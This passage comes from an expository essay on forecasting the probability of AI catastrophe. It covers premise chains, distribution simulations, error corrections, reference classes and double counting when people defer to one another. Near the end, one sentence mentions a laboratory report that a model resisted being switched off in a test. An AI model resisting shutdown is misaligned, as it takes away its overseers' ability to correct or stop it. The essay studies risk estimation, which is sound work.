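The later deadline could explain all of that difference. The two answers agree if about 42% of the risk falls before 2070 and the rest in the following 130 years. If AGI arrived in 2050 and the 6% were spread evenly over the 150 years to 2200, only 0.8% would fall before 2070, and multiplying by the 40% would give 0.3%. That is less than the superforecasters' 1% and close to the product of their medians. If most of the danger comes soon after AGI arrives, the deadline explains much less. The questions also describe different events. The one about 2200 doesn't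 require $1 trillion of damage, for example, and the group evidently considered AGI harder to build than an APS system, since it gave AGI a 40% chance and an APS system an 80% chance by the same date. The 2.4% is therefore weak evidence that working through the chain made the superforecasters' estimates too low.

### When forecasters believe the product

The superforecasters' stated total differed from the product of their probabilities for each step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, accepted the product of their own probabilities, although it was much lower than their intuitive estimate. They estimated when AI will arrive rather than whether it will cause a catastrophe, but they used the same method as Carlsmith.

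By transformative AGI they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten requirements and estimated the probability of each on the supposition that the earlier ones are met:

- Researchers invent the necessary algorithms: 60%.
- AI systems learn faster than people do: 40%.
- Running one costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of a human worker: 16%.
- Cheap, capable robots become widely available: 60%.
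- Production of chips and electricity grows enough: 46%.
- Progress escapes serious delay from regulation (70%), from AI's own effects or advice (90%), from war (70%), from pandemics (90%) and from economic depression (95%).

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that any framework with ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, so they asked whether theirs was fair. They thought they had avoided two errors: leaving out other routes and failing to condition on earlier steps. They had raised some probabilities and lowered others to fit a world on its way to AGI, in which companies build chip factories faster but war is more likely. They did not check for another possible error, reluctance to give high probabilities. To reach even 10%, the ten probabilities would need a geometric mean of 79%, and theirs is 58%.

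The deadline is more than 16 years away, so none of the ten requirements has failed for good, and the five about avoiding delay can't be scored as successes until 2043. AI has advanced a great deal since the paper came out, so anyone redoing the calculation should begin with the first three probabilities. But even if all three were certain, the other seven would hold the total to 10.4%. A reader impressed by recent progress therefore has to decide whether it also makes robots, chip factories and a light regulatory response more likely. People tend to be too timid in making this kind of revision.

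Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were entitled to change their minds after doing the calculation. Their definition is demanding, and their earlier intuition may have been about AI that is very impressive but doesn't meet it. If so, the breakdown corrected a confusion. But their surprise could equally have meant that some of the ten numbers were too low, and we can't tell from the product which explanation is right.

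### Replacing single numbers with distributions

Some forecasters have tried to improve the premises by giving each one a range of possible values instead of a single number. Alex Bates did this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) with a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumed AGI would be invented and had no 2070 deadline. The respondents' average answers multiplied to 18.7%, while their average direct estimate of the risk from out-of-control AGI was 23.2%. Among the 14 self-described experts, the corresponding figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The direct estimates were therefore higher by about a quarter among all respondents and a third among the experts. This suggests that the fallacy has a much smaller effect than some accounts imply, at least among people who see the premises and the overall question in the same survey.

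Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each premise, and multiplied the answers together. A single very low answer makes the whole product very low, because the other answers can't exceed 100%. Just over half of the simulations came out below 3%. Bates summarized the results with their geometric mean, the 5,000th root of their product, which was 1.6%.

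The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes mostly from that last step. Independent draws don't change the expected average of a product, and Bates's rough figure for the simple average is 15%. The simple average is also the right one for deciding what to believe. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%. Her probability of catastrophe is the average of the two, about 15%, so she should pay up to about $15 for a ticket worth $100 if catastrophe happens. If she set her price by the geometric mean, 1.7%, she would turn down bets on which she expects to make money.

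Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilizations. The method suits that question because the average number of civilizations can be a poor guide to the probability that there are none. If a coin toss decided whether the universe has ten billion other civilizations or none, the average would be five billion, but the chance of none would still be 50%. Each of Bates's simulations already gives a probability, however, and averaging probabilities over the possible cases gives the overall probability.

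In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, one reader asked whether a geometric mean over possible worlds could have any meaning as a subjective probability. Someone replied that a related average, the geometric mean of the odds, is a good default for combining the forecasts of equally informed people. But each of Bates's 5,000 results combines answers from several people, and perhaps nobody holds that combination of views. Bates acknowledged that the method breaks down if the premises are correlated. If respondents who are pessimistic about one premise are usually pessimistic about the others, shuffling their answers separates high numbers that belong together, and even the simple average comes out too low.

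The simulations are still useful for deciding what to investigate. Bates found that the high-risk and low-risk results differed most in people's answers about whether humans could contain a misbehaving AI. Evidence on that premise could move an estimate a long way in either direction, which the single figure of 18.7% doesn't show.

### What to do when the two figures disagree

A forecaster whose product is 5% and whose direct judgement is 10% should find out why before she changes either. The simplest explanation is that the two numbers are probabilities of different events. In her direct judgement she may, like Ines, have counted misuse of AI, which her premises exclude, or she may have had no deadline in mind. She can estimate any missing route separately and add it to the product.

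She should then revisit the later premises. For each one, it helps to write down what would most likely have made the earlier premises true, and then to estimate the later premise's probability in that scenario. If the same cause keeps turning up, she can make it a premise.

Following Soares's suggestion, she can also test her result by listing things that would together be enough for survival and multiplying their probabilities, as she did for the things that must go wrong. Each product is a lower bound on the probability of its outcome. If she gets 5% for catastrophe and 22.5% for survival, her premises leave 72.5% unassigned, and her probability of catastrophe could be anywhere from 5% to 77.5%. Her final number depends mostly on the futures that neither list describes, so she has to think about what happens in them.

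The direct judgement needs the same scrutiny. It may be just a number she has heard from friends, or it may skip a step she would doubt if she noticed it. If writing out the steps reveals such a step, she should lower the direct judgement and keep the product. A difference as small as the one in Bates's survey is hardly worth investigating, given how rough the inputs are. But a gap as large as the one between 0.4% and 15% means that at least one of the numbers doesn't express what she thinks. If she still can't explain the gap after these checks, she should record both figures and treat it as evidence that her argument may be inadequate, rather than adjusting the premises until they multiply to the answer she had in mind.

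## Allowing for error in the argument, and using base rates

A gap that a forecaster can't explain is a reason to doubt her argument. She can quantify that doubt by estimating the chance that the argument is adequate and the chance of catastrophe if it isn't. Ines chose 80% for the first and 20% for the second, which raised her estimate from 5% to 8%. The formula she used comes from work on risks far smaller than the ones people attribute to AI. The effect of the correction is much easier to predict for those smaller risks.

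### A reported risk of one in a billion

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what someone should believe after reading a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They answered that the figure is only the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The people who wrote the report can't have included the chance of a mistake they don't know about. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

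P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument looks solid, and the reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that it has a serious flaw. If it does, she thinks the chance of a catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, and the first half adds about one in a billion. Her probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

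One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that an argument is seriously flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious error is probably higher.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculation. The theory is general background knowledge, the model applies it to the case, and the calculation gets a number out of the model. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old using a theory that didn't include radioactivity, which scientists hadn't yet discovered. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model ignored the contribution of the lithium-7 in the bomb, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected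 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

Doubt about an argument is easier to estimate when it is split into doubts about the theory, the model and the arithmetic. Someone who thinks the theory is 95% likely to be adequate, the model is 80% likely to be adequate if the theory is, and the arithmetic is 99% likely to be right should think the whole argument is about 75% likely to be sound.

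Small chances of error add up in a long argument. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator, took about 30 steps to conclude that the chance of creating a planet-destroying form of matter was less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. The accelerator had been running for five years when the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a real flaw in the reasoning. Their corrected figure was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a reassuring argument doesn't always mean the danger is greater.

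A second argument helps if it could hold even when the first fails. Physicists who studied whether CERN's Large Hadron Collider could produce a dangerous black hole argued that any such black hole would evaporate. They then argued that one that didn't evaporate would keep its electric charge, in which case similar black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth has survived. Finally, they calculated that even a stable, neutral black hole would grow too slowly to matter, or else similar ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Carlsmith's three-premise version of his argument offers much less reassurance of this kind, because it relies on the same ideas as his six-premise version.

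### A reported risk of 5%

Once the chance that an argument is flawed reaches tens of percent, correcting for it matters whatever probability the argument gives. Ord and colleagues thought the correction hardly mattered for moderate probabilities, where it might make the difference between 10% and 10.001%, which is true if the argument is almost certainly sound. Nobody can be that sure of an argument about AI when its reviewers' estimates of the overall probability range from 0.00002% to above 77%.

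The table applies the formula to an output of 5%.

| Chance the argument is adequate | Fallback 1% | Fallback 5% | Fallback 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.6% | 5% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 3.4% | 5% | 11% |
| 30% | 2.2% | 5% | 15.5% |

The result is a weighted average of the output and the fallback probability, so it always lies between them. Allowing for model uncertainty can therefore raise or lower an estimate. It will usually raise an output of one in a billion and lower a very high one, because almost any fallback is less extreme. Model uncertainty is a reason to lower an estimate only for people who would expect less danger without the argument, though it is often cited on the assumption that a speculative argument probably overstates the danger.

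The same doubts about an argument can move two people's estimates in opposite directions. Suppose Carlsmith and Soares each thought their own argument 60% likely to be adequate, and would each put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it were not. Carlsmith's estimate would rise from 5% to 11%, and the 77% that Soares got from three premises would fall to 54%. They would still disagree, but by 43 percentage points instead of 72.

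### Doubts that the product already includes

Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate already allows for a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible by 2070. A reader who shares this doubt might therefore give the argument a 65% chance of being adequate and use a fallback estimate of zero. She would get 3.3%, but she would have discounted twice for the same possibility.

The general mistake is to treat the 94.9% chance that at least one premise is false as the chance that the argument fails. In the safety report example, an argument with a false premise is unsound. But a chain of probabilities assigns each premise a probability rather than taking it as true, so the calculation can be adequate even if half the premises turn out to be false, just as a forecast of a 30% chance of rain can be a good forecast on a dry day.

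P(not A) should reflect only doubts that the forecaster can't account for by changing the probability of a single premise. For example, her conditional probabilities may not reflect a cause that links several premises. She may have entered an unconditional probability by mistake. Future AI may not divide neatly into systems with "objectives" of their own, which would leave some of the questions without a clear answer. If she suspects that her probability for premise 5 is too low, she should raise that probability instead. If she thinks 20% and 60% are equally good values for it, she should enter 40%.

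A forecaster can allow for routes to catastrophe that the argument omits either in the argument's estimate or in her fallback, the probability she would give if the argument were wrong. Carlsmith added a percentage point or two to his estimate for scenarios outside his premises. Someone who does the same shouldn't then use those scenarios to justify a high fallback.

### What the fallback probability means

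The fallback is the probability the forecaster would give to catastrophe if she learned only that the argument was worthless. Refuting an argument for catastrophe usually removes a reason to expect it without showing that we are safe, so she returns to the probability she would have given without the argument rather than dropping to zero.

Suppose a bank's software gives a borrower a one-in-a-billion chance of default, although one in 50 similar borrowers default. If there is a 1% chance that a bug has made the output meaningless, the probability of default is at least 1% × 2%, or one in 5,000. One in a billion is the probability inside the argument, and a person outside it should have a probability closer to one in 5,000. A bug could have made the software's figure too high or too low, but the figure is so far below the 2% base rate that any weakness in the software is a reason to move part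 of the way back.

The estimate for a lottery ticket doesn't need this correction, because it is already the base rate. A ticket in a draw with a billion tickets has a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. The possibility that the organizers rigged the draw doesn't change that estimate, because there is no reason to think they rigged it for this ticket.

The bank can base its 2% on thousands of past borrowers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that existential risk from AI has no reference class, unlike the risk of a car accident, which an insurer can estimate from the records of similar drivers. Kokotajlo's essay on the phrase "outside view" distinguishes a reference class, which needs a large sample of closely similar cases, from an analogy, which can rest on a few cases that are less similar. His example of an analogy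 is being torn between thinking of AI as a technology and thinking of it as a new intelligent species.

By that standard, forecasters choosing a fallback estimate for AI have only analogies. This is a good reason to distrust any precise figure, but they still need a fallback, because they have to believe something about the cases where their arguments fail.

### Failed prophecies and the missing record of extinction

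Skeptics most readily compare predictions of AI catastrophe with earlier predictions of doom. The blogger algon33 sets out this argument in *the doomers were right*, without arguing for or against it. The argument is that Socrates thought books would ruin people's memories, and later critics feared coffee shops, textile machines and television, yet the world has thrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI to the fears about coffee.

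The best argument for using this reference class is that people may predict disaster whether or not there is any danger. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) cites the number of technological apocalypses that people have widely expected, and similarities in how the ideas spread, as signs of a common pattern. If there is such a pattern, widespread fear of AI is only weak evidence that AI is dangerous. This is mainly an objection to raising an estimate because so many people are afraid. It is a weaker objection to an argument from stated premises. The article also acknowledges that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate separately.

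Failed warnings alone can't provide a base rate, because a list that contains only false alarms will give a rate of zero however dangerous the world is. The count also has to include cases where people worried too little, such as tobacco and leaded gasoline, which killed or poisoned great numbers of people. Most of the familiar false alarms concerned social decline, so they are weak evidence of how often warnings of extinction come true.

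Narrowing the reference class to extinction creates a different problem. *Red-teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that estimates of existential threats from technology should start from the base rate for human extinction, which is zero. Zero may be harmless as a starting point for further adjustment, but it is much too confident as a fallback, because an event that hasn't happened in a limited number of trials can still have a substantial chance of happening in the next one.

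Some researchers doubt that our survival is evidence of safety at all. No one could look back on the extinction of their own species, so all observers find that their species has survived, however high the risk was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, concluded that people who rely on the historical record systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would destroy observers, such as the largest asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Tegmark and Bostrom found the same flaw in the accelerator's safety case, which treated the Earth's long survival as evidence without allowing for this selection effect. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the supposed bias doesn't exist.

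Suppose the risk of human extinction has been either 0.1% or 50% per century for the last 20 centuries. Humanity had a 98% chance of surviving this long at the lower rate, and about one chance in a million at the higher. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, it nearly rules out the higher rate. If it doesn't, because anyone around to ask would have seen humanity survive at either rate, we learn nothing from it about which rate is right.

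A forecaster estimating AI risk can mostly ignore this dispute. Nobody has yet lived alongside AI that outperforms people at everything, so humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about the risk from such AI on either view. The forecaster can also use records that survivors can observe, such as the extinction of other species.

### Experts who feared their own work

Scientists worried that their own work might end the world long before AI researchers did. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* recounts that in 1945 the physicist Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues a bet on whether the first nuclear test would set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe had already calculated that this was almost certainly impossible, and the test went ahead safely. Particle accelerators, which raised similar fears, have also been safe.

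This class has the advantage that the people raising the alarm understood the technology. But it contains very few cases, all of them dangers that physicists investigated and judged negligible. In each case they could name a mechanism and use established theory to calculate whether it would work. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for AI, and many AI experts have not judged the danger negligible.

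Even scientists' dismissals aren't always reliable. The Castle Bravo nuclear test went wrong nine years after the first one, although everybody understood the stakes. Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how little a few cases can establish. It estimates the chance of an event on the next trial by adding one imaginary occurrence and one imaginary non-occurrence to the record. After three safe outcomes in three trials, it gives a one-in-five chance of disaster on the next. We know enough else about physics experiments to reject that figure, but three successes alone can't rule it out.

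### New technologies and more capable species

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) compares reference classes for this question most directly. He accepted that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented, but thought it fitted loosely into several classes that could serve as a starting point. The table gives his figures for a fifty-year period.

| Reference class | What he counted | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
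|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | Chance of human extinction | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% |
| Existing AI systems | Chance of an incident that kills everyone | 0% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| More capable species | Share of other species driven extinct | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |

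AI most obviously belongs to the class of inventions. No earlier invention has wiped us out, so estimates based on this class depend on one's prior assumptions. Freitas-Groff used a variant of Laplace's rule that adds half an imaginary disaster and half an imaginary escape to the record. After n real escapes, it gives a probability of disaster of 0.5/(n + 1). His estimates range from 6.3%, which corresponds to about seven escapes, to 0.6%, which corresponds to about 81. They differ because he counted either broad categories of threatening inventions or individual ones, and he admits that deciding what would have seemed threatening is subjective.

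The survival record is also compatible with much more danger than these averages suggest. A record like ours would be less than 1% likely only if each invention had at least a 5.5% chance of causing extinction on the longer count, or 49% on the shorter. The usual objection to this reference class, that earlier inventions didn't make plans of their own, also suggests that the danger is higher. But people learned to control most of those inventions through trial and error, and may do the same with AI.

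The argument for looking at species is that worries about AI already rely on comparing AI with them. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their future depends on human decisions because people are cleverer. Freitas-Groff adds that instrumental convergence should apply to intelligent animals as well as to AI, so natural history is a partial test of the idea.

The results depend heavily on which animals count as intelligent. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after people reached their habitats, which gives a rate of 50% for humans. Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven species of great ape. Averaged over all eight, the rate falls to 6.25%, and over some 450 primate species to 0.1%. Carlsmith had made a similar point in his report, that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. The 50% rate is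 the relevant one if the danger begins only above some threshold of ability that humans alone have crossed, but the lower rates are more informative if intelligence is only one of several things that made humans destructive.

There are good reasons to doubt the comparison altogether. Humans drove animals extinct partly by hunting them, and AI would have no need to hunt us. People also design AI and can try to make it safe, whereas the animals had no part in designing humans.

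Extinction is also too narrow an event for a fallback estimate of existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of control. Humans could survive without controlling their own future, as gorillas do. Freitas-Groff therefore estimated how much of humanity's resources AI might come to control, and got averages of 16% to 26%, compared with 0.03% to 4% for extinction. He expected the probability of existential catastrophe to fall between the two ranges. That is a loose guide at best, because AI controlling a fifth of the world's resources differs from a one-in-five chance of humanity losing everything.

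His estimates of extinction risk range from 0.03% to 4%, mostly because of the choice of average. The lower figure is a geometric mean across the classes, and the higher one is an arithmetic mean. As with Bates's simulations, the arithmetic mean is the right one for deciding what to believe.

Critics call this exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps choosing the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exchange shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. A forecaster can use these comparisons to set a fallback estimate in case her argument is inadequate. Suppose that without the argument she would think AI equally likely to resemble earlier technologies, with a 1% chance of catastrophe, or a more capable species, with a 20% chance. Her fallback is then 10.5%. If her argument gives 5% and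 she thinks there is a 60% chance that it is adequate, her overall estimate is 7.2%.

### Davidson's model built from base rates

Base rates can also supply the inputs for a full model. Davidson's (2021) *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* uses them to estimate when AGI will arrive, defining AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. The model uses only the length and scale of the research effort and the fact that it had not produced AGI by the end of 2020. Davidson left out everything known about how AI systems work and what they can do.

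He began with Laplace's rule. Researchers had tried for 64 years since the field's founding in 1956 and failed each time, so the chance of success in the next year was one in 66, and the chance by 2036 was about 20%. But the rule also implies that the founders had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year, which is absurd. Davidson replaced the 50% with a "first-trial probability" that he drew from four reference classes:

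- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, which he considered the most informative class, suggested a chance of between one in 3,000 and one in 50 per year.
- Transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 suggested less than one in 100, since otherwise we should expect an implausible number of them to arrive each decade.
- Developments that transformed work and society suggested less than one in 130, because there have been so few.
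- Notable mathematical conjectures suggested about one in 170, the yearly rate at which mathematicians had resolved them.

The conjectures had the best data, but Davidson found them the least relevant. He settled on a starting chance of about one in 300 per year. After 64 years without success, the yearly chance falls to one in 364, which gives a 4% chance of AGI over the next 16 years. That rises to 8% if growth in the number of researchers is used instead of calendar years, and to 15% with growth in the computing power used to train AI. Combining these approaches, and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

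Davidson describes this combination as a way to form an "all-things-considered judgment," but in the terms used here it is still a model output. He set the weights by intuition and offered the result as a prior to update on other evidence. AI's great progress since 2021 provides plenty of such evidence, but the model reflects it only through growth in research and computing, because its inputs don't include what the systems can do.

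A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of the framework, called it useless, arguing that the idea of a first trial at building AGI makes no sense. In Davidson's report, the trials are a convenient way to describe uncertainty about the total effort AGI will take, and he found that changing the mathematical form would affect the results much less than changing the inputs. This is a stronger defense of the framework than of the 8% estimate, which still depends on which reference classes he picked and how he weighted them.

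A base-rate model needs a correction for error as much as a chain of premises does. The research group Epoch AI came close to applying one when it asked its staff how likely each of five timeline models was to be essentially accurate. Davidson's model, with a median date after 2100, received 28% of the weight. A model by Ajeya Cotra, which uses brains and evolution to estimate how much computing AGI will need, had a median of 2052 and received 50%. But Epoch AI scaled the weights to add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for the possibility that all five models are wrong. It also cautioned that the weights did not necessarily reflect its staff's all-things-considered beliefs.

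### The charge that these corrections are arbitrary

Both numbers a forecaster adds to her argument are guesses, and she could choose them to get any answer she likes within wide limits. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea how likely disaster would be if the collider's safety argument failed. Forecasters of AI risk are strongly tempted to work backward from the answer they expect. Robins, for example, once thought his estimate of 37.5% was far too high and used several "Bayes factors" to reduce it to 3.38%. Allowing for undiscovered mistakes, as the AI Futures Project did when it moved its dates later, involves a similar judgement.

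Kokotajlo has the same worry about people who correct for bias. They notice one bias, decide by feel how far to move their estimate, and don't look for biases that push the other way.

Leaving a model's estimate uncorrected is also a guess. Anyone who adopts a model's 5% as her belief is in effect assuming either that the argument is certainly adequate or that the probability would also be 5% if it weren't. Both assumptions are harder to defend than a rough estimate.

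A forecaster can also check how much her total depends on her fallback, which is her guess at the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues did this for the collider by asking what someone would have to believe to consider it safe enough. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a figure that low. If a model's output is 5% and the forecaster gives its argument a 60% chance of being adequate, her total must lie between 3% and 43%, whatever her fallback. A total of 10% requires a fallback of 17.5%, and she can check whether any of the comparisons above supports one that high.

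The correction could also be mistaken, as could any correction to it, and so on. Ord and colleagues applied their method to their own paper. Even with a 90% chance that they were wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, a reported risk of one in a billion would become about one in ten million, 100 times the reported figure. In the AI case, someone who takes her 20% fallback from a comparison with other species might give the comparison only a 50% chance of being sound, and otherwise expect 5%. Her fallback would then drop to 12.5% and her total from 11% to 8%. If she is also only half sure of the 5%, that doubt affects a fifth of her total weight, and the next round would affect a tenth. She can stop once another round would change the total by less than her uncertainty about the original premises.

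The order in which she chooses the numbers matters more than the number of rounds. If she writes down both the chance that her argument is adequate and her fallback estimate before she multiplies, the result can surprise her. But if she picks 60% and 20% because they produce the 11% she already had in mind, the formula adds nothing to her direct judgement.

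## Recording your own judgement before deferring to others

Ines should write down her 8% before she moves toward the forecasting panel's 2%, because once she has mixed the two figures, it is hard to recover her independent impression. People worked out the reasons for keeping such a record well before p(doom) became a common topic, and some of them thought everyone should defer more.

### Where the term came from

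In April 2008, writers on the blog Overcoming Bias were discussing whether people should accept the majority's opinion when it conflicts with their own. A commenter, Rolf Nelson, complained that there was no accepted term for "the opinion of each person, before they factored in the opinions of the others." Finney (2008), in *Naming beliefs*, responded that these opinions are arguably more helpful to know than the adjusted ones, even for a majoritarian, someone who thinks we should usually believe what most people believe. A majoritarian has to find out what most people think, and if they have all already adopted what they take to be the majority view, counting their opinions mostly measures their guesses about one another.

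Finney asked readers for a name. As *Independent impression* recounts, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression", and Anna Salamon and others seconded it. The economist Robin Hanson proposed "independent belief" and "first impression". The readers never clearly settled on one. "First impression" would have been misleading, because someone can spend months forming an independent impression.

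Salamon and Rayhawk (2009), in *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice*, compared passing on unchecked beliefs to passing on germs. They wanted simple habits that would help accurate beliefs spread and contain inaccurate ones, even when people couldn't tell which were which. One option was to pass on only what you have verified yourself. That would stop an idea from surviving merely because many people believe it, but it would severely limit what people could share, since anyone can verify so little. Nelson's distinction seemed better to them. People could keep sharing what they had learned from others, as long as they labeled it separately from their own impressions.

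The idea then attracted little attention until 2017, when the researcher Katja Grace applied it to forecasters' track records. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) independently introduced an equivalent pair of terms, "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

In 2021 Michael Aird proposed a set of norms based on the distinction on the Effective Altruism Forum. He tries to keep track of both his independent impression and his all-things-considered belief, and to say which one he is stating. He tries to feel comfortable stating his independent impression even when people with more expertise disagree, but he makes decisions using his all-things-considered belief. For example, his own impression was that a permanent dystopia could plausibly be more likely than human extinction. Few people who had thought hard about existential risk seemed to agree, so he moved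 his all-things-considered belief some way toward their view and used it to guide his career. He still mentioned his own impression occasionally, because he thought a community whose members never do so will end up too certain and too uniform.

### What counts as deferring

An independent impression can draw on other people's reasons, but not on the fact that they hold the view. Suppose an engineer tells Ines that companies could not hide a dangerous AI system for long, because it would need a conspicuous amount of electricity. If she would find this argument just as convincing without knowing who made it, it belongs in her independent impression. If she can't follow it and is persuaded only because the engineer is eminent, she is deferring to the engineer.

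Salamon and Rayhawk defined impressions differently, counting only evidence that a person has verified herself. By that definition, almost nobody would have an impression of AI risk. Ines, for example, hasn't tested any AI systems and has to trust the people who have.

Hanson (2009), in *Comment on 'The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice'*, liked the proposal but doubted that it had a natural cutoff. He wasn't sure whether to call something an impression or a belief if he had recently looked it up in an encyclopedia and someone else vaguely remembered looking it up long ago. Another reader replied that some languages build such distinctions into their grammar. In Eastern Pomo, a verb takes one of four endings depending on whether the speaker knows something directly, sensed it without seeing it, inferred it, or heard it from someone else.

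A forecaster recording her own judgement needs a rule for what to accept from others. A practical one is to accept their evidence but not their estimates of the probabilities she is trying to judge. Ines can accept a laboratory's report that a model resisted being switched off in a test, but she shouldn't accept the laboratory's probability of catastrophe or of any of her premises. By this standard, even an estimate calculated from a model can contain deference. Carlsmith drew partly on expert opinion for his first premise, so his 5% partly reflects other people's judgement.

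Recording your own judgement is harder when you can predict what other people will say. A reader of Grace's 2017 post on track records described thinking along these lines: my own figure is 20%, but I expect you to say 60%, so I now believe 40%. The 40% gives half the weight to the other person's opinion before that person has stated it. The reader worried that as people do this more often, their recorded impressions will become more accurate but less useful.

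Lewis similarly recommends that people with no peers to consult ask whether they would expect many equally reasonable people to agree with them. This is good advice for someone forming a final belief, but it comes too early for someone recording an impression. If Ines expects critics to find a particular flaw in her argument, that flaw is a reason she should take into account in her impression. If she only expects them to give a lower number, she should record her impression unchanged and adjust afterward.

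The word "independent" can also be misleading. An impression is independent in the sense that its owner hasn't deferred to others, but two people who have read the same books and talked to the same friends will tend to make the same mistakes. Carlsmith worried about this when he noticed that most of his friends and colleagues already feared AI. Recording impressions prevents people from counting one person's opinion twice, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all learned from the same report.

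### Three people speaking in turn

A small example shows how much double counting can matter. Omar, Petra and Ruth each have an independent impression of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, and they announce their figures one after another at a meeting. Each gives half the weight to their own impression and half to the mean of the figures they have already heard.

| Speaker | Own impression | Mean of earlier figures | Figure announced |
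|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 60% | none | 60% |
| Petra | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| Ruth | 5% | 47.5% | 26% |
| Mean of the three | 25% | | 40% |

The announced figures average 40%, although the three impressions average 25%. Nobody has lied or done anything unreasonable. The averages differ because Omar's impression accounts for all of his own figure, half of Petra's and three eighths of Ruth's. This gives it 62.5% of the weight in the final average, compared with 21% for Petra's and 17% for Ruth's.

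Omar has this influence only because he spoke first. If the three had spoken in the opposite order, they would have announced 5%, 7.5% and 33%, for an average of 15%. The same people with the same impressions can therefore produce an average of 40% or 15%. It may be right to give Omar's view extra weight if he knows more about AI than the others, but not because he spoke first.

The first speaker's share of the weight falls slowly as more people join. If ten people follow the same rule, the first speaker gets 35% instead of an equal share of 10%. With a hundred people, the first speaker still gets 11% instead of 1%.

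The announced figures also make the group look more united than it is. Omar's impression is 12 times Ruth's, but his announced figure is only a little over twice hers. A newcomer might reasonably conclude that these people roughly agree, and defer to them more than if she had heard 60%, 10% and 5%.

Lewis gives a similar case. Adam has a credence of 0.8 in some claim. Beatrice's own credence is 0.4, but she moves to 0.6 after hearing Adam's. Charlie also starts at 0.4, and averages this with Adam's 0.8 and Beatrice's revised 0.6 to get 0.6. The correct average, using the three original figures, is 0.53. Charlie's is too high because it includes, as Lewis puts it, "one-and-a-half helpings" of Adam's credence. Lewis therefore thinks that it is usually more helpful for people to publish their own view, and that the all-things-considered figure is mostly for private use.

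A listener who knew exactly how each person had deferred could calculate that person's own estimate. Petra's 35% is halfway between 60% and her own figure, so her own figure must be 10%. But people seldom know how much weight they gave to others, let alone announce it, so writing down their own impression beforehand is much easier than reconstructing it.

The 40% would be a fair average if Omar had explained his reasons and they had persuaded Petra to raise her estimate to 35% and Ruth to raise hers to 26%. Those figures would then be their independent impressions, and nobody would be counting Omar's opinion twice. The announced figures are the same in both cases, so the person taking notes can't tell which happened unless the speakers say why they changed their estimates.

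### Information cascades

Petra and Ruth give their own impressions half the weight. In an information cascade, people ignore their own evidence altogether because of what they have seen others do. Economists study cascades in which people choose one after another, and each can see the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them.

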